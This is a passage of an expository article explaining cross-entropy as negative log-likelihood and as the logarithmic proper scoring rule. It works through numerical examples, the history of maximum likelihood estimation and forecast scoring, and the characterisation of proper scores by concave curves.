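# Cross-entropy as negative log-likelihood and as a proper scoring rule

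## One formula with two names

Cross-entropy measures how well predicted probabilities fit the outcomes that occur. For a single outcome, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave that outcome. If the forecast is a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the cross-entropy is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. If the day is dry, it is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. Engineers minimise cross-entropy when they train language models and many other classifiers.

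Two older fields use the same expression under other names. Statisticians call it the negative log-likelihood and minimise it to fit a model to data. Ronald Fisher formalised this method in 1922, and Adam Mickiewicz University's *Cross-Entropy, KL Divergence, and Maximum Likelihood* traces its roots to Daniel Bernoulli and Carl Friedrich Gauss. Decision theorists and weather forecasters call it the logarithmic score and use it to penalise forecasters in a way that makes honest probabilities their best strategy. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) dates this idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

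All scores below are losses, so lower is better. Logarithms are natural, which gives values in nats, unless bits are specified. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### What a language model predicts

A probabilistic model outputs a distribution over the possible outcomes instead of a single guess. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy four-word vocabulary. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one word from this distribution, appends it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase.

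Real models work with tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare one such as "beeaaaach" (the example in Columbia University's language-processing course *COMS 4705*) breaks into several. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had 50,257 possible tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Each of its predictions was therefore a list of 50,257 probabilities summing to one.

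To calculate those probabilities, the network first computes one raw number for each token in the vocabulary from the text so far and the model's parameters, which are a great many adjustable numbers. The softmax function then exponentiates the raw numbers, which makes them positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes them sum to one. In the toy example, the softmax turns the raw numbers 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into the four probabilities above.

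A loss measures how bad a prediction was, once the outcome is known. If the next word is "all", the loss in the toy example is −log 0.44, or 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of log 50,257, about 10.8 nats, on every token. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous body of text.

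During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens of the training text, whatever it predicted for them. If it gave most of its probability to "the" where the text has "all", the error adds to the loss, but the next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". The standard name for this, given by Jurafsky and Martin, is teacher forcing. Because the text is fixed in advance, nothing the model outputs during this kind of training can change which token comes next. During generation, the model's own earlier output becomes part of the context.

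### Three words and two models

Suppose that, in a large body of text, "tea" follows the phrase "she poured a cup of" 50% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "milk" 20%. Let q be these frequencies and p be the probabilities a model predicts. One model predicts q exactly. Another predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so it is overconfident about tea.

| Next word | Frequency q | Exact model's probability | Its loss | Overconfident model's probability | Its loss |
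|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.7 | 0.357 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| milk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.1 | 2.303 |

Start with a single occasion. A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated probability distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. The losses in the table come from one particular scoring rule, the logarithmic score:

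S(p, y) = −log p(y)

where y is the word that occurred. It has rivals. The quadratic or Brier score, for instance, charges the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s. For the exact model and the word "tea" that comes to (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

On any one occasion the better model can have the worse score. When the word is "tea", which happens half the time, the overconfident model's loss is lower by 0.336. It gives that advantage back on the other two words, and to see by how much one has to average. Cross-entropy is the expected logarithmic score when outcomes come from q and the prediction is p:

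H(q, p) = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

For the exact model the average is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.030 nats. For the overconfident model it is 0.5 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 1.122 nats.

The first figure, 1.030, has a name of its own. It is the entropy of q, written H(q), and it is what remains when the prediction is perfect: a model can know the exact frequencies of tea, coffee and milk and still not know which word is next. The difference between the two figures, 0.092, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting p when outcomes follow q:

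D(q‖p) = H(q, p) − H(q) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p equals q. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a set of statistics notes, calls this Gibbs' inequality. The divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance between two distributions, although people often describe it as one. If outcomes follow 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and the prediction is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, the extra loss is 0.092. If the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.085.

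The entropy of q does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. The lowest possible divergence is zero, while the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of q. A loss of 1.122 is therefore not enough to judge how good a model is, since most of it may be uncertainty that no model could remove. For ordinary text nobody knows q, so nobody can subtract the entropy exactly.

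In communication engineering, where this sense of the word "entropy" comes from, the same losses measure code length. For long messages, a code suited to the frequencies q uses on average about H(q) bits per word, which is 1.49 in the example. A code built for the overconfident model's probabilities uses about 1.62, and the divergence is the number of extra bits wasted per word.

### From an average to a sum over data

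A statistician starts with data and does not know q. Suppose the phrase appears ten times, followed by "tea" five times, "coffee" three times and "milk" twice. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to all the observations together, here the product of ten probabilities. For the exact model this is 0.5⁵ × 0.3³ × 0.2², about 0.0000338, and for the overconfident model it is 0.7⁵ × 0.2³ × 0.1², about 0.0000134. The ten words are therefore about 2.5 times as probable under the exact model.

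Products of many small numbers are awkward, and with thousands of tokens a computer rounds them to zero. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The negative log-likelihood of observations y₁, …, yₙ is

−log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) − … − log p(yₙ)

which comes to 10.30 for the exact model and 11.22 for the overconfident one. Divided by ten, these are 1.030 and 1.122, the two cross-entropies again. The gap of 0.92 over ten words is ten times the divergence, and e raised to the power 0.92 is 2.5, the likelihood ratio.

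The figures agree exactly because the counts 5, 3 and 2 happen to match the true frequencies. If the ten words had been seven teas, two coffees and one milk, the average loss would have been 0.887 for the exact model and 0.802 for the overconfident one, so the worse model would have had the lower loss. The average loss over a sample is exactly the cross-entropy under the sample's frequencies but only an estimate of the cross-entropy under q, and much of what can go wrong in fitting a model comes from the difference between the two.

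Cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood are two names for the same idea. EPFL's *Classification*, a page from a Swiss university course, describes cross-entropy as the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of observations, "a new name and not a new quantity". LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, from Munich, defines it as the expected negative log-likelihood of a model when the data come from another distribution. Both are right, but the first takes the average over a data set and the second over the distribution that the data come from.

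Machine learning code also uses "cross-entropy" for the loss on a single token. The "correct" distribution assigns 1 to the token y that occurred and 0 to every other token, so the sum reduces to −log p(y), the logarithmic score. Because this distribution has zero entropy, the cross-entropy for a single token also equals the KL divergence.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The text's negative log-likelihood is therefore the sum of the next-token losses under teacher forcing, and programs usually report their average. The example above holds one context fixed, but a real training loss averages over millions of different contexts, each with its own distribution of next tokens.

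Papers on language models often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. In the example, it is 2.80 for the exact model and 3.07 for the overconfident one. A perplexity of 3 means the average loss equals that of a uniform guess among three options. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because splitting the same text into more tokens changes the number of predictions being averaged.

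### Two traps in the vocabulary

The word "score" has two meanings in this literature. In "logarithmic score" it means the number −log p(y). In classical statistics it means the gradient of the log-likelihood, which lists the rate of change with respect to each parameter. At the parameters that fit the data best, this gradient is normally zero, while the logarithmic score is at its minimum and usually well above zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out the confusion in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Machine learning adds a third meaning. "Score matching", a technique behind some image generators, uses the gradient of the log density with respect to the data point rather than the parameters. It minimises another scoring rule, the Hyvärinen score, whose formula contains this gradient. Below, "score" always means the output of a scoring rule.

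The sign can also mislead readers. Gneiting and Raftery, whose paper is a standard reference, treat scores as rewards that the forecaster wants to maximise, so their logarithmic score is log p(y). The exact model's score for "tea" is then −0.693, where the table has 0.693. Gneiting used the opposite convention in slides hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, where scores are penalties and −log p(y) appears as the "ignorance score". Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work treats scores as penalties. They add that these scores ought to be called loss functions, but that it is too late to change the name. Readers told that one forecaster has a "higher log score" have to check which convention is being used before they know who did better.

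Works also differ in whether they put the prediction or the distribution of outcomes first, and the order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Here the distribution of outcomes, q, comes first in H(q, p) and D(q‖p), while the prediction, p, comes first in a scoring rule S(p, y).

### What the formula is used to decide

The first use of the formula is to decide which model fits the data best. Maximum likelihood estimation takes a family of models, one for each setting of the parameters, and chooses the setting with the lowest negative log-likelihood. The argument for this method is based on how the chosen setting behaves as the amount of data grows.

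The second use is elicitation, which means designing a payment so that a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, their expected charge is S(p, y) averaged over outcomes y drawn from q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting q minimizes the expected charge for every q, and strictly proper if every other report makes it higher. Charging the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the forecast is proper, as Strimmer Lab show, but any forecast with the right mean does equally well, so the forecaster has no incentive to report the rest of the distribution truthfully. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 should expect to be charged 0.092 more than if they had reported their belief.

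*Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, draws the usual conclusion that the log score "incentivizes forecasters to report their true belief about the future". Language models train on the same formula. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. The first two (predicting web text, then imitating good responses to instructions) minimise cross-entropy, and the third uses reinforcement learning or other reward-based methods. A paid forecaster has a belief and chooses what to report, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters until the output fits a text, so the shared formula does not show that a model trained this way has an incentive to be honest. Whether the word "incentive" means anything for gradient descent, and if so what it is an incentive to do, is a third question, which cannot be settled by the algebra used to answer the other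 two.

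## Why fitting a model by likelihood leads to the formula

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and a statistician wants to estimate θ, its probability of heads. The statistician assumes that θ is the same on every toss and that the tosses are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for another. Each head then contributes a factor of θ and each tail a factor of 1 − θ, so the probability of these ten results, in the order they came, is

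θ⁷(1 − θ)³

With the data fixed and θ free to vary, this expression is the likelihood. Minus its logarithm is

−7 log θ − 3 log(1 − θ)

which is the sum of ten logarithmic scores, one for each toss. At the lowest point of this curve its slope, −7/θ + 3/(1 − θ), is zero, and that happens at θ = 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate is simply the share of heads. Joseph-Louis Lagrange found the general version in 1769, as Stigler recounts in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007). However many categories there are, the probabilities that make a sample most probable are the frequencies in the sample.

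The negative log-likelihood is 6.11 at θ = 0.7 and 6.93 at θ = 0.5, so the estimate does not fit the data much better than a fair coin does. The data determine θ more precisely when the curve rises more steeply on either side of its minimum. The second derivative, 7/θ² + 3/(1 − θ)², measures this and equals 47.6 at θ = 0.7. The Fisher information is the expected value of this second derivative at the true θ, and for n tosses it equals n/[θ(1 − θ)]. Substituting n = 10 and the estimate 0.7 gives 10/0.21, again 47.6. The approximate standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is one divided by the square root of the information, or 0.145 here.

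The value for a fair coin, 0.5, is therefore less than one and a half standard errors from the estimate, so ten tosses are too few to rule out a fair coin. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate would still be 0.7, but the standard error would be 0.0145, and 0.5 would be almost fourteen standard errors away.

### Models that predict one thing from another

Most models predict an outcome y from an input x, such as a label from an image or the next token from the text so far. The probability of observing a particular pair is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. If the model only describes y given x, the first factor does not depend on θ. It adds the same constant to the negative log-likelihood whatever θ is, so it has no effect on which θ is best. What remains to minimise is

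−log p(y₁ | x₁, θ) − … − log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The tokens of a text are far from independent, but the sum still applies because each prediction takes the earlier tokens as input. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* works out a simple case, the Markov chain, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on its context, the k symbols before it. The maximum likelihood estimate of that probability is the relative frequency with which the symbol followed that context in the data. A language model replaces this table of frequencies with a network whose parameters are shared across all contexts, but training minimises a sum of the same form.

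For continuous outcomes, a probability density replaces the probability. If errors follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, the negative log density is a constant times the squared error, plus another constant. Maximizing the likelihood then minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is how Gauss derived least squares in 1809.

Grünwald's example also shows how the method can overfit. If the statistician can choose k as well as the probabilities, then for n symbols of data there is a chain with k = n − 1 that starts with the first n − 1 symbols and gives the last one probability 1. Its negative log-likelihood is zero, the lowest possible, but it only reproduces the data.

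The algebra does not explain why anyone should want the parameters that make the data most probable. Fisher presented the method in 1912, before he had the reasons for it. *R.A. Fisher and the making of maximum likelihood 1912-1922* (Aldrich, 1997) traces how his justifications changed over the next ten years. According to Stigler, the statistician Karl Pearson rejected a short paper by Fisher in 1916 on the grounds that it gave no convincing rationale for the method. Statisticians have since offered several rationales based on different assumptions.

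### Likelihood as evidence

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability of the observations if that value were correct. This is different from the probability that the value is correct, which also depends on how plausible each value was before the observations were made. Fisher thought it was a mistake to assume, as was usual, that all values were equally plausible beforehand.

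A ratio of likelihoods avoids the problem. The ten tosses are 2.28 times as probable if θ is 0.7 as if θ is 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, people should therefore multiply their odds for 0.7 against 0.5 by 2.28 after seeing the tosses. They may still disagree about the coin, but the factor is the same whatever odds they started with, which is a good reason to call the ratio a measure of evidence.

The likelihood principle is the stronger claim that all the evidence about θ in the data is contained in the likelihood function, so two data sets with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. Suppose one experimenter planned to toss a coin ten times, while another planned to keep tossing until the third tail, which happened to come on the tenth toss. Both saw seven heads and three tails, and both likelihoods are proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. But the usual test of whether the coin is fair uses the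 probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this favourable to heads, which is 17% under the first plan and 9% under the second. Accepting the likelihood principle therefore means rejecting this kind of test, which is one of the most common tools in statistics.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two milder ones. Under the sufficiency principle, two results carry the same evidence if they agree on a summary that contains all the relevant information. Under the conditionality principle, if a random draw decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run matters. Statisticians still dispute the proof. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argued that the theorem lacks a necessary hypothesis and is almost vacuous once that hypothesis is added. The philosopher Deborah Mayo published another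 objection in 2014. Peña (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, defended the proof, arguing that Mayo's version of the sufficiency principle differs from the one the proof needs.

Even if the likelihood principle is right, it concerns the whole likelihood function and doesn't imply that we should choose the θ that maximises it. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on θ and averages over the posterior gets a probability of heads of 0.667 from the same ten tosses, without violating the principle. The argument from evidence therefore supports using −log p to compare candidate models, but minimising it needs a further reason. The argument also assumes that the model family is right, at least when the likelihood ratio is meant as evidence about the coin. If θ changed from toss to toss, the coin would have no single probability of heads.

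### Consistency

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true parameter as the data grow. Maximum likelihood chooses the member p of the family that minimises the average of −log p(y) over the data. Let q be the distribution that produces the data. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value, the cross-entropy H(q, p). By Gibbs' inequality, H(q, p) is lowest when p equals q. If q is in the family, then with enough data q will have a lower average loss than any other given member, so the minimiser should converge to q.

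For a family with finitely many members, this is a proof. With infinitely many, each rival eventually has the higher average loss, but at every sample size some rival might still have the lower one. The average losses therefore have to converge for all members together, and Harold Hotelling's attempted proof of 1930 failed because he had not established this. Abraham Wald and Harald Cramér gave more satisfactory proofs in the 1940s, under long lists of conditions. One condition is that different parameter values must give different distributions, since otherwise no amount of data would let us distinguish them.

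An example that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948 shows why the conditions matter in practice. A laboratory measures many objects twice each. Every object has its own unknown true value, but the variance of the measurement error is the same for all. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of that variance converges to half the correct figure, because each new object adds a parameter along with its two measurements. The method estimates each object's value as the midpoint of its two measurements, which makes the errors look smaller than they were. Stigler regards the example as a warning for modern models with very many parameters, where the data may contain too little information about each parameter.

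Another example is a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and spreads. If one of them is centred on a data point and its spread shrinks towards zero, the likelihood rises without limit, so it has no maximum. Analysts deal with this by restricting the parameters or using a local maximum instead.

Consistency is a modest property that many other methods share, including estimation with other strictly proper scores. Fisher called an estimate consistent if it equals the true parameter when calculated from the whole population, which is slightly different from the modern definition. For example, one can estimate the spread of a normal distribution by averaging either the absolute deviations from the mean or their squares, each with a suitable correction. Both methods give the right answer for the whole population, so both are consistent in Fisher's sense. However, Fisher pointed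 out that someone using absolute deviations needs about 14% more observations to be as precise as someone using squares, which give the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Efficiency

The strongest traditional argument for maximum likelihood is Fisher's claim that it uses data as fully as possible. In modern terms, no regular estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. An estimator is regular if the distribution of its errors does not change abruptly between neighbouring values of the true parameter.

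Fisher's 1925 argument, as Stigler reconstructs it, starts with the slope of the log-likelihood at the true θ. Over repeated samples, this slope has mean zero and variance I, the Fisher information. For any estimate T that is roughly normally distributed around θ with variance V, the variance of the slope splits into a part that T accounts for and a remainder, just as an agricultural trial splits the variation in yields into the effect of fertiliser and the rest. The part that T accounts for is 1/V. It cannot exceed the total, I, so V is at least 1/I. Under the usual conditions, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches this lower bound as the data grow. The share of heads in n tosses reaches the bound at every sample size, since its variance is exactly θ(1 − θ)/n.

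In 1930 Hotelling wrote to Fisher about a difficulty. An estimator that always returns 0.7 has no variance, and it is perfect if 0.7 is the coin's true probability. Requiring consistency excludes this estimator but not subtler versions of it, such as one that Joseph Hodges produced in 1951. His estimator for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is the average of the n observations, halved if it is closer to zero than n^(−1/4). When the true mean is zero, this estimator has a quarter of the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples, and for any other true mean it is eventually just as good.

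Hodges's rule does badly when the true mean is close to zero but not equal to it. With 10,000 observations, the average has a standard error of 0.01, and the rule halves any average smaller than 0.1. If the true mean is 0.05, the rule almost always halves the average to about 0.025, which is wrong by two and a half standard errors. Lucien Le Cam proved in 1953 that the parameter values at which an estimator can beat the bound have total length zero. The word "regular" excludes estimators like Hodges's. *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* recounts objections by Jacob Wolfowitz and Johann Pfanzagl to this exclusion, since excluding other estimators does not prove that the remaining one is best. Le Cam's theorem answers much of the objection, because it shows how little the excluded estimators could gain.

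The bound has more serious limits. It concerns large samples and a fixed number of parameters. In 1955 Charles Stein showed that, in some problems with several parameters, shrinking the estimates gives a lower total squared error than maximum likelihood whatever the true values are. The calculation also assumes that q is in the family, because both the variance of the slope and its relation to the curvature come from averaging over data that the model describes correctly.

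### Code length

The last argument does not need a true distribution. Suppose someone wants to send a list of drinks in binary, with 0 for "tea", 10 for "coffee" and 11 for "milk". This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends without separators. Only a few codewords can be short, because each one restricts the rest. Once 0 means "tea", for example, every other codeword has to begin with 1. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of the possible strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than one, which is known as the Kraft inequality.

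Numbers that add up to at most one can serve as probabilities. The three codewords correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the length of each is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to turn a measure of complexity into prior probabilities. Conversely, any distribution p has a prefix code whose lengths are −log₂ p(y), rounded up to whole bits. Grünwald explains that rounding adds at most one bit in total if the sender codes the entire message as one unit. The negative log-likelihood of the data, in bits, is therefore the length of the message that encodes them with a code built for the model, and maximum likelihood picks the model whose code makes this message shortest.

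Choosing a code does not require assuming that the data came from the matching distribution, and Grünwald stresses that the data may not have come from any distribution. The argument instead requires a reason to want short descriptions. His reason is that any regularity in data makes them compressible, so finding a short description means finding a regularity.

This reading also shows what is wrong with memorising the data. Coding the ten tosses with θ = 0.7 takes 8.8 bits, while a fair-coin code takes 10. But the receiver cannot decode the message without knowing θ. To convey θ, the sender can first state the number of heads, which has eleven possible values. That takes another 3.5 bits, for a total of 12.3, which is more than the fair-coin code needs. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data take 881 bits and the number of heads about 10, well below the 1,000 bits of the fair-coin code.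 The minimum description length principle, introduced by Jorma Rissanen, is to minimise this total rather than the negative log-likelihood alone. It penalises the memorising Markov chain because a description of the chain has to contain the data.

### When the family does not contain the truth

Fisher distinguished specification, the choice of a family of distributions, from estimation, the choice of a member of that family. He called specification "entirely a matter for the practical statistician". In practice the family is often misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the distribution behind the data. For example, incomes do not exactly follow a bell curve, and nobody supposes that human writing came from a neural network with some particular setting of its parameters.

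If q is not in the family, only the last step of the consistency argument fails. The average loss of each member p still approaches H(q, p), because the law of large numbers does not require q to be a member. But the minimiser cannot be q, so the estimate converges to the member with the lowest cross-entropy, which is also the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from q.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) traces the result back to Peter Huber. Hirotugu Akaike then pointed out its connection with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Halbert White developed the theory in 1982 and named the estimator "quasi-maximum likelihood". *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) presents White's theorem as following Le Cam's work of 1953 and Akaike's of 1973. The theorem's most important condition is that a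 single member of the family must be closest. If two are equally close, the estimate may keep switching between them.

When the model is wrong, the standard error needs more correction than the estimate. If the model is right, the curvature of the average loss (A) equals the variance of the slope for a single observation (B), and the variance of the estimate is 1/(nA). If the model is wrong, A and B can differ. *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data* (2021) gives White's general formula, A⁻¹BA⁻¹, which must be divided by n to give the variance of the estimate. If a clerk mistakenly recorded each of the ten tosses twice, a model of twenty independent tosses would still give an estimate of 0.7, but its standard error would be 0.102. White's formula, applied to the ten pairs, would give the correct standard error of 0.145.

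The theorem establishes what the estimate converges to, but not whether that limit is a good choice. The distance between two distributions can be measured in many ways, such as by adding up the squared differences between their probabilities or taking the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If q is in the family, it is the closest member by any reasonable measure. If it is not, the closest member can depend on the measure, and maximum likelihood leads to the one that is closest by the Kullback-Leibler measure. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) introduces that measure only as "a good candidate".

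Efficiency cannot justify maximum likelihood when the model family is misspecified, because efficiency is about estimating a true parameter and a misspecified family has none. Code length does give people who want to compress data a reason to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits they waste per observation. That reason does not apply to someone who wants good probabilities only to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

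The estimate is a function of the results of tosses that were over before the fitting began, and nothing so far has involved a forecaster, a belief or a payment. Any reason to prefer the Kullback-Leibler divergence when every available model is wrong has to come from what people want to do with the probabilities.

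## Why paying a forecaster leads to the formula

A farmer deciding whether to cut hay wants to know how likely rain is. A forecast helps only if it states what the forecaster believes, and the farmer cannot check that directly. But the farmer can wait for the weather and then set the payment, for instance by deducting a charge from a fixed fee. Let S(p, y) be the charge for reporting p when y occurs. Because the farmer does not know the forecaster's belief q, S has to be strictly proper, meaning that whatever q is, the forecaster's expected charge is lowest only when p = q.

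### A payment that encourages exaggeration

Paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose the payment is $100 times that probability. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain and reports it expects 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30, or $58. If they report 100% instead, they get $100 when it rains and nothing when it stays dry, so they expect $70. For anyone who thinks rain more likely than not, the expected payment rises steadily with the report, so they do best by reporting 100%. The farmer then cannot tell a belief of 51% from a belief of 99%. Charging the absolute difference between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) has the same defect, and showing this is an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes.

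Under the logarithmic score, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.611 by reporting 70%. Reporting 90% cuts the charge for rain from 0.357 to 0.105 but raises the charge for a dry day from 1.204 to 2.303, so the expected loss rises to 0.765. If the forecaster reports 100% and the day is dry, the charge is infinite.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports p. If the forecaster raises p slightly, the logarithmic charge falls at a rate of 1/p if it rains and rises at a rate of 1/(1 − p) if it does not. The expected saving is therefore 0.7/p and the expected cost is 0.3/(1 − p). At p = 0.7 both equal 1, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the report. At p = 0.9 the saving is 0.78 and the cost is 3. Under the proportional payment, the rates are 0.7 and 0.3 at every p, so raising p always increases the expected payment. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log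 probability is strictly proper scoring rule* does this calculation for any belief and finds that the saving and the cost are equal only when the report matches the belief.

### The proof for any number of outcomes

A forecaster who believes q but reports p expects to be charged more than for reporting q, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper by Gibbs' inequality, which has a short proof.

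1. Take the sum only over outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible, those with q(y) above zero. If the report gives any of them a probability of zero, the expected charge is infinite and the report is certainly worse than honesty.
2. For any positive number x, log x ≤ x − 1, because the curve log x lies below the straight line that touches it at x = 1. The two sides are equal only at x = 1.
3. Put x = p(y)/q(y) and reverse the signs. This gives log [q(y)/p(y)] ≥ 1 − p(y)/q(y).
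4. Multiply both sides by q(y) and add up. The left side becomes the divergence. The right side becomes 1 minus the total probability that the report gives to the possible outcomes, and it cannot be negative because that total is at most one.
5. For the divergence to be exactly zero, step 2 has to hold with equality for every possible outcome, so p(y) = q(y) for all of them. These probabilities already add up to one, which leaves nothing for the other outcomes, and p is the same distribution as q.

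The Book of Statistical Proofs gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

Step 4 depends on the rule that the reported probabilities must not add up to more than one. Otherwise, the forecaster could give every outcome a probability of 1 and never pay anything. The rule means that the forecaster can lower the payment for one outcome only by raising it for others.

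### From weather verification to personal probability

By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper published by the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) complained that grading tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because they often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect the grade than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way".

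Brier's solution was the quadratic score, averaged over occasions. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier stated that someone who repeats the same forecast scores best by giving the actual frequencies. He supported the case for reporting one's actual beliefs with experience rather than a proof. He wrote that a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Some of the forecasters who tried the score over several months objected to it. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

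Two years later, I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a paper on rational action, well outside the tradition of Fisher. John McCarthy, who later designed the programming language Lisp, then posed the general problem in a 1956 paper. As he recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981), he had imagined a weatherman whose pay depended on the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed, and had tried to find which payments would get the weatherman to state his real probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with first looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety. Gleason pointed out an error in McCarthy's paper in the case of just two kinds of weather. By then McCarthy had lost interest, and he admitted in the letter that he never understood exactly what was at issue.

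Leonard Savage was more interested in measuring opinion than in grading forecasters. He held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and a scoring rule is a way to find out what someone's are. His paper on the subject came out in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's last section, writes that the paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Nine of the paper's ten sections are mathematical, and they include a description of every proper score. Savage called his version of that description "figurative". Also in December 1971, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis, the mathematics of curves that bend only one way, to generalise McCarthy's earlier result. Gneiting and Raftery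 later made Savage's description rigorous.

### Every proper score comes from a concave curve

The description is easiest to see with two outcomes. Draw a graph with the forecaster's belief in rain, q, along the bottom and the expected charge up the side. For any fixed report, the expected charge is

q × (charge if it rains) + (1 − q) × (charge if it stays dry)

which is a straight line in q. Every possible report has its own line, and a forecaster with belief q wants the report whose line is lowest at q. If the score is proper, that is always the honest report. The lowest available charge at each q is therefore what an honest forecaster expects to pay, H(q). A curve made of the lowest points of many straight lines is always concave, meaning that it never bends upwards.

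The reasoning also works in reverse, so any concave curve H gives a proper score. When the forecaster reports p, we draw the line that touches the curve at p. We charge the forecaster the line's height at q = 1 if it rains and its height at q = 0 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q then expects to be charged the line's height at q. A concave curve never rises above a line that touches it, so this expected charge is at least H(q), and reporting q achieves that minimum. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report does as well, and the score is strictly proper.

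Write H′(p) for the slope of the curve at p. The recipe is then

charge if it rains = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

charge if it stays dry = H(p) − pH′(p)

The quadratic score comes from H(p) = 2p(1 − p), whose slope is 2 − 4p. The charge for rain is 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(2 − 4p), which simplifies to 2(1 − p)², and the charge for a dry day is 2p². These are Brier's squared differences, added over the two outcomes. The logarithmic score comes from H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), whose slope is log(1 − p) − log p. When we substitute these into the first line, the terms in log(1 − p) cancel and the charge for rain is −log p. The charge for a dry day is −log(1 − p).

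With more than two outcomes, the touching line becomes a flat surface and the formula is

S(p, y) = H(p) + h(y) − Σ p(z) h(z)

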